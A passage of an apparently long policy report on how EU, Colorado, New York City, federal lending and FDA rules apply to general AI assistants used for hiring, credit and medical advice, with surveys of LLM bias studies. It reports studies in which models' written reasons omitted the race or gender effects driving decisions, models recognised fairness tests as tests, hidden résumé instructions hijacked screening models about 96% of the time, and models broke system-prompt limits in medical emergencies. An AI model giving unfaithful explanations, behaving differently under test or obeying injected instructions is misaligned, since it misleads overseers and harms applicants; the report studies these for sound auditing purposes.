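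A midstream developer would have to make reasonable efforts to obtain all the documentation from the developers of its components and make it available to customers. In the draft's example, a company builds an application on other companies' language models. If it markets the application for consequential decisions, it must collect the model developers' documents "to the extent possible" and share them with buyers.

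The draft rule covers only documentation that the act requires. If the model's developer never marketed the model for such decisions, it owes no documents, and the integrator has nothing to collect. The draft also mistakenly cites the act's section on deployers' disclosures to consumers as the source of this documentation requirement. And it seems to require sharing only with deployers that "further configure" the product, which could leave out an employer that uses it exactly as sold. The integrator's own documentation duties would still apply.

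Some arrangements fit none of these roles. If a staffing agency runs the assistant and sends an employer ten names, the 190 applicants it rejected may never have dealt with the employer. In August the Colorado Department of Law asked the public whether the agency or the employer should give those applicants notice, and whether a vendor that runs a tool for a deployer should have to help with requests for data and corrections. It also asked whether developers should have to disclose their test results, or state that they had done no tests.

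The rules of 19 November may differ from this August wording on midstream developers and documentation.

### The recruiter's shortlist under both laws

The table shows how these rules apply to the same ten names, assuming that the EU's high-risk duties have begun and that the shortlist materially influenced the decision.

| Route | EU AI Act | Colorado's 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Public assistant whose developer excludes hiring in all its materials | The employer may become the provider. The developer owes it no documents. | The developer owes no documents. The employer owes notices if its own configuration ends the exclusion for chat tools. |
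| Public assistant sold for "any task at work", with no terms on hiring | On the Commission's reading, the developer is the provider. On BSA's, the employer is, and the developer must cooperate. | The employer owes notices. The developer owes documents only if the slogan counts as marketing for hiring. |
| Integrator's hiring product | The integrator is the provider and can obtain documents from the model's developer. The employer is a deployer. | The integrator owes the employer documents. The model's developer owes them only if it meant or marketed its model for such products and knew of this one. |

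The integrator's product is the easiest case in both places. An employer that buys it gets instructions and a statement of the product's limits. In Colorado, the employer also gets notice if the integrator changes the underlying model in a way likely to affect the rankings.

The employer is still worse off than a bank with a traditional scorecard, because the integrator may know little about the model's training data. Colorado allows for this by requiring developers to describe the data only "to the extent known". In its August notice, the department asked when a developer should be excused for not knowing.

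### Explanations without information

An employer in Colorado can owe explanations to applicants even when the developer owes the employer no documentation. For example, an employer might write standing instructions for rating applicants into an assistant whose developer forbids that use and has never marketed it for hiring. If a court decides that these instructions take the assistant outside the chat exclusion, the employer is using a covered ADMT. The developer's documentation duties still don't apply, because it didn't sell the assistant for this purpose.

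The employer might argue that its own configuration of the tool was enough to trigger the developer's duties, since the act does not specify who must have "configured" it. But that reading would require a developer to support a use it had prohibited, which conflicts with the act's reference to intended and contracted uses.

Before using the tool, the employer must notify applicants. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language, explain the applicant's rights, and offer a way to request more information. That information includes the tool's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data used.

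The employer knows which assistant it used and that it uploaded the applicant's CV. It may not know which version of the model produced the reply, because a chat service can switch between several. If the assistant could search the web, the employer also may not know whether the assistant looked up the applicant.

The act requires this additional information only "to the extent the deployer receives the necessary information from the developer" under the documentation rules. Taken literally, this means an employer that breaks the developer's terms and receives nothing has to disclose less than one that buys a properly documented hiring product. Both employers must still describe the tool's role.

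The draft rules put more of the risk on employers. According to *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, an employer would break the August version if it could not explain how the tool influenced the decision, how the tool used the person's data, or the main reasons for the adverse result. The firm concluded that a tool whose vendor cannot supply those reasons "will not be usable" for employment decisions in Colorado. Another law firm, Seyfarth, warned that organisations may need explanations of individual decisions and records of where data came from that their vendors do not now provide.

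The October draft went further on data. As Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, describes it, a deployer had to identify sources by name, including particular data brokers, schools and employers. The draft presumed that the deployer knew where its vendor's information came from, and even where a data broker got its data. If someone asked for personal data that the deployer did not hold, the deployer had 15 days to list every third party that did. Crenshaw called naming sources infeasible for companies with complicated supply chains. The Chamber wanted deployers to disclose categories of sources or, at a minimum, to name only the company that supplied the data directly.

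The Chamber has a good argument against the presumption. The act excuses a deployer for information it never received, and a rule presuming that the deployer has the information would remove much of that excuse. The Chamber's argument is weaker if the employer chose the tool knowing that the developer prohibited the use and would not document it. Making employers responsible for choosing tools they can explain would close the gap without forcing developers to support uses they have refused.

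That would be hardest on small employers, which rarely negotiate with a model's developer. Zweifel-Keegan points out that Colorado's act, unlike California's privacy rules, applies to nonprofits and sets no minimum size for businesses.

### What developers prohibit and what they advertise

In these examples, the developer forbids all use of its model for hiring decisions. But several large developers have published policies that allow this use if a human reviews the decisions. They revise these policies often, so an employer needs the version in force on the day it makes a decision.

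OpenAI's *Usage Policies* of October 2025 prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment, housing, credit, insurance and medicine without human review. The company's terms for individual users have been stricter, forbidding the use of output about a person for any purpose that could have a legal or material effect on that person, such as credit or employment decisions.

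Anthropic's *Usage Policy* of September 2025 lists résumé screening and hiring tools among its high-risk uses. It permits them if a qualified professional reviews the result before it becomes final and the organisation discloses its use of AI. These conditions apply to products whose output reaches consumers, not to dealings between businesses.

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* of December 2024 is closer to OpenAI's. It bans automated decisions made without human supervision that materially harm individual rights in fields such as employment, healthcare, finance and housing.

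| Developer | Decisions about people | What it has advertised |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Allowed with human review, but the terms for individual users forbid them | A version of ChatGPT for hospitals, for tasks such as discharge summaries and clinical letters |
| Anthropic | Allowed, with review and disclosure for consumer-facing products | A version of Claude for healthcare that can propose whether an insurer should approve a treatment |
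| Google | Allowed with human supervision | Ready-made Gemini prompts for HR staff, such as questions for screening candidates |

Anthropic's healthcare product comes closest to making a consequential decision. At the product's launch in January 2026, Anthropic described how Claude could check a treatment request against the insurer's coverage rules and the patient's records, then propose a determination for the insurer to review. That use is consistent with Anthropic's usage policy because a person makes the final decision. The description would also be strong evidence that Anthropic marketed the tool to influence coverage decisions, although Colorado exempts health insurers covered by HIPAA from most of the act. OpenAI's hospital tasks and Google's HR prompts are mostly for preparing documents related to decisions that people make.

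None of the three general policies would clearly release its developer under Article 25(2). A company that allows hiring decisions with human review has not specified that customers must keep its system out of high-risk use, because a hiring tool is still high-risk when a human reviews its output. The policies also do not meet the conditions of Colorado's exclusion for chat tools, which requires a ban on using generated content in consequential decisions even when a human makes the decision. OpenAI's terms for individual users come much closer to meeting both tests.

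If a developer's usage policy expressly allows résumé screening with human review, an employer in Colorado could argue that the developer "licensed" the tool for that use and so must give the employer documents. The developer would answer that allowing a use is not the same as licensing a product for it. The employer's argument is stronger against a policy like Anthropic's, which names résumé screening and sets conditions for it, than against a general ban on unsupervised decisions.

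## What audits and explanations require of a language model

Even with full documentation from its suppliers, an employer or lender has to meet duties that regulators designed with scoring models in mind. New York City requires an independent bias audit of hiring tools every year, and federal credit rules require lenders to tell refused applicants the main reasons. A scorecard suits both duties because it treats an application the same way every time, and the reasons for a refusal can be read from its table. An auditor can also count the selections a language model makes, but the results may hold only for the prompt used. The model can state reasons for a refusal too, though they may not be what led to it.

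### The impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 measures bias with an impact ratio. NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which contains the detailed rules from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, defines it as a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose the recruiter's 200 applicants are 120 men and 80 women, and the recruiter asks the assistant for 16 names instead of ten:

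| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 120 | 12 | 10% | 1.0 |
| Women | 80 | 4 | 5% | 0.5 |

The ratio for women is 5% divided by 10%, or 0.5. An auditor must repeat this calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Hispanic women. If the tool gives scores instead of choosing people, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. In one of the department's examples, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women scored above the median for "culture fit", so the ratio for women was 0.82.

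The rules set no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes one of 0.5 has met its duty to audit, even though the federal hiring guidelines of 1978, which the city's method follows, treated anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool chose well, since a tool that shortlisted everyone would score 1.0 for every group.

Sixteen selections are too few to support a firm conclusion. If the assistant had chosen two more women and two fewer men, the ratio would have been 0.9. Even if sex had no effect on selection, women would get four or fewer of the 16 places about 16% of the time. The rules deal with small samples by letting several employers pool data from their real use of a tool. An auditor may use test data, such as invented applications, only when there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit.

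### Why the ratio belongs to one set-up

Pooling makes sense for a scorecard because every employer uses the same points table. The ratio still depends on who applies, so one scorecard can produce 0.9 for one vacancy and 0.6 for another. With a general assistant, the ratio also depends on the recruiter's prompt, the form of answer requested, the order of the files and the model version. Two employers that give the same assistant different prompts are using different tools for the purposes of an audit.

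Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, measured how much the prompt can affect a model's decisions about whom to interview. They gave models the same résumés under names associated with Black and White candidates, always with an instruction not to discriminate. With a bare prompt, the gap in interview rates was close to zero. When they added Meta's name, location and a description of its culture, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning before answering, but returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

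The job advertisement is also part of the prompt. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models gave women lower scores when the advertisement used assertive, stereotypically masculine language, and more communal language partly reversed the effect. The candidates were explicitly labeled by demographic group, and these labels were the main cause of the effect, so it may be smaller for real applications.

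The order in which a model reads résumés can change its choice even when the wording stays the same. For *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) built 210 résumés for 14 jobs by adding and removing qualifications, so they knew which of two versions was stronger. All four models they tested, whose parameters anyone can download, picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second, and two picked it less than half the time when it came first. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found the opposite tendency in five newer models, which slightly favoured the first candidate in a list of four. If a recruiter uploads applications in alphabetical order, such a tendency could lead to different results for different ethnic groups, because their surnames are distributed differently across the alphabet.

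An audit of a model's scores could also produce a different impact ratio from an audit of its yes-or-no answers, even for the same applicants. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, the model MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100. When asked for a yes or no, it shortlisted both versions every time.

### What studies of hiring have found

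Researchers usually test for bias with applications that are identical except for the name. This isolates the effect of the name, whereas an impact ratio compares real groups whose qualifications may differ. The two measures are hard to convert into each other. If a name lowers the chance of selection by two percentage points, the impact ratio is 0.8 when the favoured group's selection rate is 10%, but 0.96 when it is 50%.

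Some early results matched familiar human prejudices. HR Dive reported that in a 2024 test of 550 résumés, AI tools favoured White-associated names 85% of the time. Those tools were embedding models, which match texts by similarity and do not write answers. Studies of chat models disagreed. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two studies of the same version of ChatGPT 3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias in résumé screening, and the other found none.

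The direction of bias has since changed for many models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used one prompt to ask 14 models whether to invite candidates to a phone screen. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names and men. Every model released in 2024 or later either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black names, and most also favoured women. The paper attributes the change to the rewards developers use in post-training. Its evidence about older models is thin, because only one of the 14 dates from 2023. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found a slight preference for women and non-White candidates and suggested the same cause.

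Other studies complicate this account. In *AI in hiring*, a VoxDev summary of their study, Jiafu An and colleagues report that leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models for salary estimates, and all five gave men higher figures. The male and female versions of the résumés also differed in wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. With identical wording in 300 résumés, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior HR expert. In an older experiment, reported in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026), models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were more likely to hire women, but most of the models recommended paying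 them less.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested the newest models and found the least evidence of differences between demographic groups. None of their 36 planned comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

| Study | Models | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoxDev | Leading models before 2025 | About 361,000 invented résumés | Women favoured, Black men disadvantaged |
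| Karvonen and Marks | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and open models | 111 real IT résumés under different names, and 116 written scenarios | Gaps of up to 12 points for Black and female candidates, once the prompt was realistic |
| Gao and colleagues | 14 models, 2023 to 2026 | 24,024 pairs per model for race, 48,048 for gender | From 2.12 points for White names to 3.01 for Black names; from 1.92 for men to 5.80 for women |
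| Keita and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral | 2,484 résumés in 12 versions each | Salary estimates 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and three others | 40,726 requests | No significant demographic gap |
| Roy and colleagues | Four open models | 210 résumés, with 80 Indian names for each | No significant effect of caste-associated surnames |

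The results differ partly because the studies gave models different tasks, and a model can favour women for interviews while suggesting lower pay for them. The recent results suggest that names are unlikely to have a large average effect on shortlisting by current models, but this is less reassuring for an individual applicant. Roy and colleagues found no overall effect of surnames, yet some individual scores differed widely. GPT-OSS-120B gave one IT résumé 85 under both the names Pooja Nadar and Pooja Duraisamy. After the researchers removed two qualifications, it gave the résumé 55 under Nadar and 78 under Duraisamy. Other pairs differed in the opposite direction, so the differences cancelled out in the average, as they would in an impact ratio.

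The city's formula also covers only sex, race and ethnicity. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) found that recent models were less biased on gender and race than earlier ones but still significantly biased on educational background. An employer could therefore publish good ratios even if its assistant marked down applicants from less prestigious colleges.

### The reasons a scorecard gives

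Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must be able to give the applicant the specific, principal reasons. Under the rule's text, as quoted on BankersOnline, citing the lender's internal standards or a failure to reach the qualifying score is not enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the rule, adds in its official interpretation that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The CFPB also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is a sufficient reason.

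The second applicant from the invented scorecard in the first section had one late account and scored 530, below the pass mark of 600. A simple way to find the reasons is to compare the points received for each fact with the most points available:

| Fact | Points received | Most available | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account 90 or more days late | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| Half the card limit in use | 150 | 240 | 90 |
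| Oldest account five years old | 180 | 260 | 80 |

The letter would list the late account first, then the share of the card limit in use and the age of the oldest account. These reasons are guaranteed to be accurate because the same table ranked them and produced the decision. A lender can choose another basis for comparison, such as the average points of other applicants, but it still uses the same numbers.

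### Whether a stated reason is the real one

A language model given the same applicant's bank statements and letter can refuse the loan and write a fluent list of reasons, but it has no points table to base them on. It generates the explanation as text, just as it generates the decision, and the explanation is faithful only if the factors it names drove the decision. A letter that cites low income when the late account caused the refusal would look reasonable but still break the rule.

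Karvonen and Marks found that a model's explanations left out an influence on its decisions. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote out its reasoning before deciding on candidates, and in one set-up it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 percentage points. The researchers read its reasoning for the 63 résumés where the decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and none of it mentioned race or gender. A few of those decisions might have changed by chance, but chance would not produce such a consistent preference for the same groups.

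A model's explanation can also misstate what is in an applicant's résumé. Roy and colleagues removed required qualifications from résumés and asked models to mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear. The share of removals the models detected ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers also found that the models' decisions often did not match their justifications. These tests measure only whether the decision, the reasons and the résumé agree. Even a consistent explanation might not describe how the model reached its answer.

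Both experiments were about hiring, and their results may not apply to lending because a loan file contains more numbers and fewer judgements. A model's explanation of a lending decision could still differ from the actual cause, so a lender would need its own evidence that the two match.

A lender can get that evidence by changing a single fact and asking the model again. If the model approves the loan in most of several attempts once the late account is gone from the file, the late account was probably a principal reason for the refusal. The lender would have to repeat this for every important fact in every refused application, and remove the fact everywhere it appears, including from the applicant's letter about it.

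A lender could instead use the model only to extract facts from documents for an ordinary scorecard. The scorecard would then determine the decision and the reasons given for it, and an employee could check each extracted fact against the statements. However, the applicant's explanation of the late account would again have no effect on the decision.

### What remains of the federal credit rules

A lender cannot avoid giving reasons for a refusal by arguing that its model is not a scoring system. Regulation B treats every method other than a statistically sound scoring system as "judgmental", and it entitles applicants refused under either type of method to specific reasons.

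CFPB guidance formerly said that a lender could not excuse noncompliance by claiming that its technology was too complicated or opaque to understand, as the law firm Krieg DeVault notes. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the agency withdrew two circulars on refusal notices on 12 May 2025, one about complex algorithms and the other about the proper use of its sample forms. The withdrawal did not change Regulation B, so the circulars' main point still follows from the rule's requirement of accurate, specific reasons.

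In April 2026 the agency amended Regulation B itself, and the changes took effect on 21 July. They left the section on refusal notices alone, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the changes. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, lists three amendments:

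- The rule no longer recognises the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be unlawful because it disadvantaged a protected group without adequate justification.
- The ban on discouraging people from applying is narrower. NCLC explains that it now covers statements, including images, but no longer other "acts or practices".
- Lenders' special programmes for disadvantaged groups face new prohibitions and conditions. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who may take part.

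The first change affects how useful each kind of test is in a dispute. Under the old rule, a claim against a lender could start from a low approval ratio for one group. Under the new rule, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if it stands in for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. A paired test is more relevant to the new rule than an impact ratio because it can show that the model responds to the name itself, but it can't show what the lender intended.

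NCLC points out that the effects test still applies to American mortgages under the Fair Housing Act and may apply to other loans under state law. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the amendments, but it did not ask the court to suspend them in the meantime.

### Bank guidance that leaves generative AI out

Banks check their scorecards through a separate practice called model validation. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2, divides validation into three parts. The bank examines whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense. It compares the model's outputs with what happened, such as whether borrowers repaid. It also keeps monitoring the model as customers and markets change. When a bank buys a model, good practice includes understanding its design and development data, even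 if the supplier keeps some of its methods secret.

According to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a note from the consulting firm CRA, the three federal banking agencies replaced most of their 2011 guidance with SR 26-2, dated 17 April 2026, and retired a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring at the same time.

The new guidance excludes language models. A footnote calls generative and agentic AI models "novel and rapidly evolving" and says they "are not within the scope of this guidance". The guidance covers traditional statistical models and other kinds of AI. For anything it doesn't cover, the footnote leaves banks to choose controls through their own risk management and governance practices.

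The guidance therefore covers a large bank's scorecard but not a language model that refuses the same loan. If the model instead reads bank statements to fill in the scorecard, the guidance still does not cover that reading, even though a misread statement changes the score just as a wrong number in the points table does.

The exclusion matters less because the guidance is not binding even where it applies. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor risk management, including poor management of a language model, leads to unsafe practices or breaks another law. Regulation B's duty to explain refusals also applies whatever tool the bank uses. Banks lack a shared account of what adequate validation of a language model would involve. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) reported in April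 that the agencies planned to request information from the public about AI models, including generative and agentic ones. In July, CRA still described that request as planned.

A bank can still apply the same three steps to a language model, including the comparison with past loans. Where theory gives little practical help in judging a design, the guidance already allows alternatives such as comparison with other models.

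### When the model changes

An audit or validation is out of date once the system it tested changes. A lender knows when it has issued a new scorecard, but may not know when a developer has replaced the model behind a chat assistant. Gao and colleagues gave three OpenAI models the same prompt and applications. GPT-3.5 favoured White names by 2.12 points, GPT-4o-mini from 2024 favoured Black names by 0.61, and GPT-5.4-mini from 2026 showed no significant gap. An employer that moved through these versions would have needed a separate audit of each.

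An audit is valid for one year under New York's rules, which do not specify that replacing the model or rewriting the prompt ends that period early. An employer whose tool was audited in January could therefore argue that the audit still applies after the developer replaces the model in March, because the employer is still using the same tool. An applicant could answer that nobody has audited the tool that rejected them. The applicant's reading seems better when the new model changes how the assistant ranks people.

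Results can vary even without an update. Vohra and Ravikiran used the setting meant to make answers as repeatable as possible, but warn that it does not guarantee identical ones. Roy and colleagues sent each request 20 times for this reason. A single answer about a borderline applicant may depend partly on chance, which is a concern when the applicant gets only one.

To reconstruct a decision later, an employer or lender would need to have kept:

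- the exact version of the model and its settings
- the product's standing instructions and the user's prompt
- the full text of the files, in the order the model received them
- the complete answer, including any reasons

A scorecard requires much less record-keeping than a language model, because anyone with the table and the applicant's facts can recalculate the score. Even a full record may not be enough to explain a language model's answer. Regulation B requires lenders to keep records of consumer applications for 25 months, and the 2026 amendments did not change its section on record retention. If the developer withdraws the model within that time, the lender can still show what the model answered but can no longer test why. A bank that runs a downloaded model can avoid this problem by keeping a copy.

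### The case that testing can be good enough

Language models are easier to audit than the people they replace because researchers can question them thousands of times about the same applicant. A human recruiter who has read a résumé cannot read it afresh under another name. The largest recent field experiment on human employers sent about 83,000 applications to 108 companies, while Gao and colleagues ran more than 24,000 matched pairs on each of 14 models. Human recruiters and loan officers can also give reasons that are not their real ones, and nobody can rerun their decisions to check.

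Good tests can also show how small any remaining bias must be. Vohra and Ravikiran, who did not find a gap, first checked their method by planting artificial disparities in rankings, and measured a planted gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48. They then added 12,000 more candidate slots to the hiring test and concluded that any penalty in hiring rankings was at most 0.052 of a position in a list of four. That is smaller than the gap of 0.067 that an earlier study had reported for charitable aid. However, the method did not reliably detect planted gaps as small as the ones in dispute, and in lending and triage the data could not rule out a penalty of 0.067.

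Vohra and Ravikiran's experiment also showed how test data can mislead auditors. When the four candidates had identical profiles under different names, the models ranked them as equal every time. They did the same when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed. When asked what the request was for, the models usually answered that it was a test of fairness or bias. An audit that uses identical résumés could therefore find perfect equality without showing whether the model treats real applicants equally. Vohra and Ravikiran solved this by varying the candidates' qualifications and balancing them across the racial groups, after which the models rarely described the request as a test.

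Sometimes engineers can repair the bias they find. Karvonen and Marks located the direction within a model's internal activity that separates, for example, Black from White names. If **v** is the model's activity at some point, **u** is that direction (with length 1) and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups, they replaced **v** with

**v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*) **u**

This moves every applicant to the midpoint along that direction and leaves the rest of the activity unchanged. Gaps of up to 11 points fell below 2.5 in every case and usually below 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The repair also worked when the only clue to race was the name of a college. It requires access to the model's internals, so an employer can do it with a downloaded model but has to rely on the developer for a closed one.

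A well-built product can also resist manipulation. Applicants sometimes hide instructions to the AI in their résumés. In tests by Roy and colleagues, these instructions succeeded about 96% of the time without protection. Clearly separating the résumé from the product's instructions reduced this to below 6%, though the protection worked better for some models than others.

All of these methods need a fixed system to test, which an auditor doesn't have when a recruiter types a new request for each vacancy. An integrator can provide a fixed system by setting the prompt, answer format and model version before it sells the product. Its customers could then share an audit, much as they would for a scorecard. An employer using a general assistant could do the same by giving recruiters a saved prompt, shuffling the applications and repeating the tests after every change of model.

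## General assistants under medical device and professional licensing law

The laws on hiring and lending regulate decisions that an organisation makes about a person. Someone who asks a chat assistant about a lingering cough or a legal settlement is instead getting advice, which other laws regulate. Medical device law covers products whose makers intend them for diagnosing or treating disease, and licensing law limits who may practise medicine, therapy or law. Both are much older than language models, and it is often unclear how they apply to a product that gives medical or legal advice only because a user asked for it.

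### How a maker's intention turns software into a device

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Federal law defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis" of disease, or in its cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention. A general assistant that can suggest a diagnosis is a device only if its maker intends it for one of these purposes.

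A company cannot settle whether its assistant is a medical device with a disclaimer, because the FDA looks for objective evidence of intent. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), that evidence includes the company's statements, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. It can also include the company's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose for which it is "neither labeled nor advertised". Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021), a law firm summary, concludes that promotional claims are no longer central to the test. The US test can therefore include more evidence than the AI Act's definition of intended purpose, which relies on what the provider writes.

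Under the rule, if the FDA has authorised a device or exempted it from premarket notification, the maker's knowledge that health care providers use it for another purpose is not enough on its own to show that the maker intends that use. A chat assistant seems to fall outside this protection, since the FDA has never authorised it and many of the people asking it about symptoms are patients.

Knowledge alone doesn't necessarily make an assistant a device, because the rule provides only that intent "may" be shown in this way. The Washington Legal Foundation's *The FDA's Intended Use Regulations Should Not Restrict Actions* (2022), from a group that opposes a broad reading, argues that the FDA must look beyond mere awareness of a use. The paper concerns unapproved uses of products the FDA already regulates, but its argument has some force here too. A search engine company also knows that people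 look up their symptoms, and few people would call a search engine a medical device.

### The exemption for software that supports clinicians

In December 2016 Congress took several kinds of software out of the device definition, including some that helps clinicians make decisions. The FDA explains how it reads that exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January that replaced a version issued on 6 January. The guidance is not binding. Software must meet all four of these criteria:

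1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

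The rule on images and signals depends on what goes into the software. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, while readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern. The FDA counts any image that software analyses for a medical purpose, even if it does not come from a scanner. Many general assistants accept photos, and a phone photo of a mole analysed for this purpose is enough to take the function outside the exemption.

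The medical information also has to be sound. Apart from facts about the patient, the FDA has in mind sources such as peer-reviewed studies and guidelines, or information independently verified as accurate and complete. An assistant could plausibly meet this requirement by retrieving a named guideline, but meeting it would be harder if the assistant answered only from its training.

The third criterion requires the software to advise a professional, rather than a patient or carer, and to leave the judgement to that professional. The software may list treatment options but may not give a specific diagnosis or directive. The January guidance softened this by saying that the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based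 on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Such software is still legally a device, so the FDA could withdraw this leniency without a change in the statute.

The FDA dropped language denying the exemption to software that produces a risk score, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness*. A score for a patient's risk of future heart problems can now benefit from the leniency, but a prediction for the next 24 hours cannot.

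The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the software's inputs, describing its method and the data behind it in plain language, reporting its clinical validation results, and flagging missing patient information. In one of the agency's examples, a tool trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The tool fails the criterion because the doctor can't see what it took from the patient's record or which variables most influenced the suggestion.

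A language model can cite a guideline and match it to the patient's record, and the doctor can check both the guideline and the match. That check would be a real review of the recommendation even if the model reached it another way. But the FDA also expects the doctor to understand how the software's logic applied to this patient, and a model's account of its own reasons may be wrong, as the hiring experiments showed.

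Software used for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion even if it gives a clear basis for its recommendations. The FDA's reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which increases when a clinician has no time to consider anything else.

A single assistant could therefore meet the criteria for one request and fail them for the next. The table assumes that its maker intends all these uses:

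| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| A doctor asks for treatment options for heart failure, with the guideline behind each | Can be exempt |
| A doctor asks which antibiotic to prescribe | A device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce if only one choice is appropriate |
| A doctor uploads a photo of a mole and asks whether it is malignant | A device, because it analyses an image |
| A nurse asks whether a patient is developing sepsis | A device, because the decision is urgent and the answer is a specific diagnosis |
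| A patient asks for treatment options for heart failure | A device, because the user is not a professional |

An integrator can avoid much of this uncertainty by building a product for one kind of request. The maker of a general assistant would have to block some requests or argue that it intends no medical use.

The exemption is politically contested. Critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought it imposed conditions that were not in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the January revisions as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. The agency did not ask for public comment first, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026)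 calls unusual for changes of this size. The guidance mentions AI techniques only in passing and has no example about a chat assistant. The statute lets the health secretary bring a software function back under device law by order if the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### Whether instructions can keep a model within the exemption

A developer might try to keep an assistant within the exemption by telling it the rules. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested this in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, using versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3 from May and October 2024.

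The researchers' prompt described the model as a decision support tool in a doctor's office that the FDA had not authorised. The model could support a professional's judgement but not replace or direct it, and the prompt specifically warned against directives in urgent cases. In each of five specialties, the researchers asked about preventive care, then about an emergency (cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose), and then pleaded, "I am just an intern and I don't know what to do." They ran every sequence five times, giving 25 answers per model for each type of request. In a second round, they added 48 examples of device and non-device software copied from the FDA's 2022 guidance.

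The table gives the share of answers that contained device-like advice, such as a specific diagnosis or treatment:

| Request | GPT-4, rules only | GPT-4, rules and examples | Llama-3, rules only | Llama-3, rules and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Plea from the "intern" | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The preventive care figures cover only final answers. With the rules alone, Llama-3 began to give device-like advice in one of five family medicine runs and three of five psychiatry runs, then replaced the text with a refusal.

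In emergencies, GPT-4 broke the rules every time, and the examples made no difference. The plea was meant to make the models break the rules, but GPT-4 broke them less often after it. The examples seem to have made Llama-3 more likely to break the rules after the plea. These smaller differences are less reliable than GPT-4's result in emergencies because the 25 answers come from only five scenarios.

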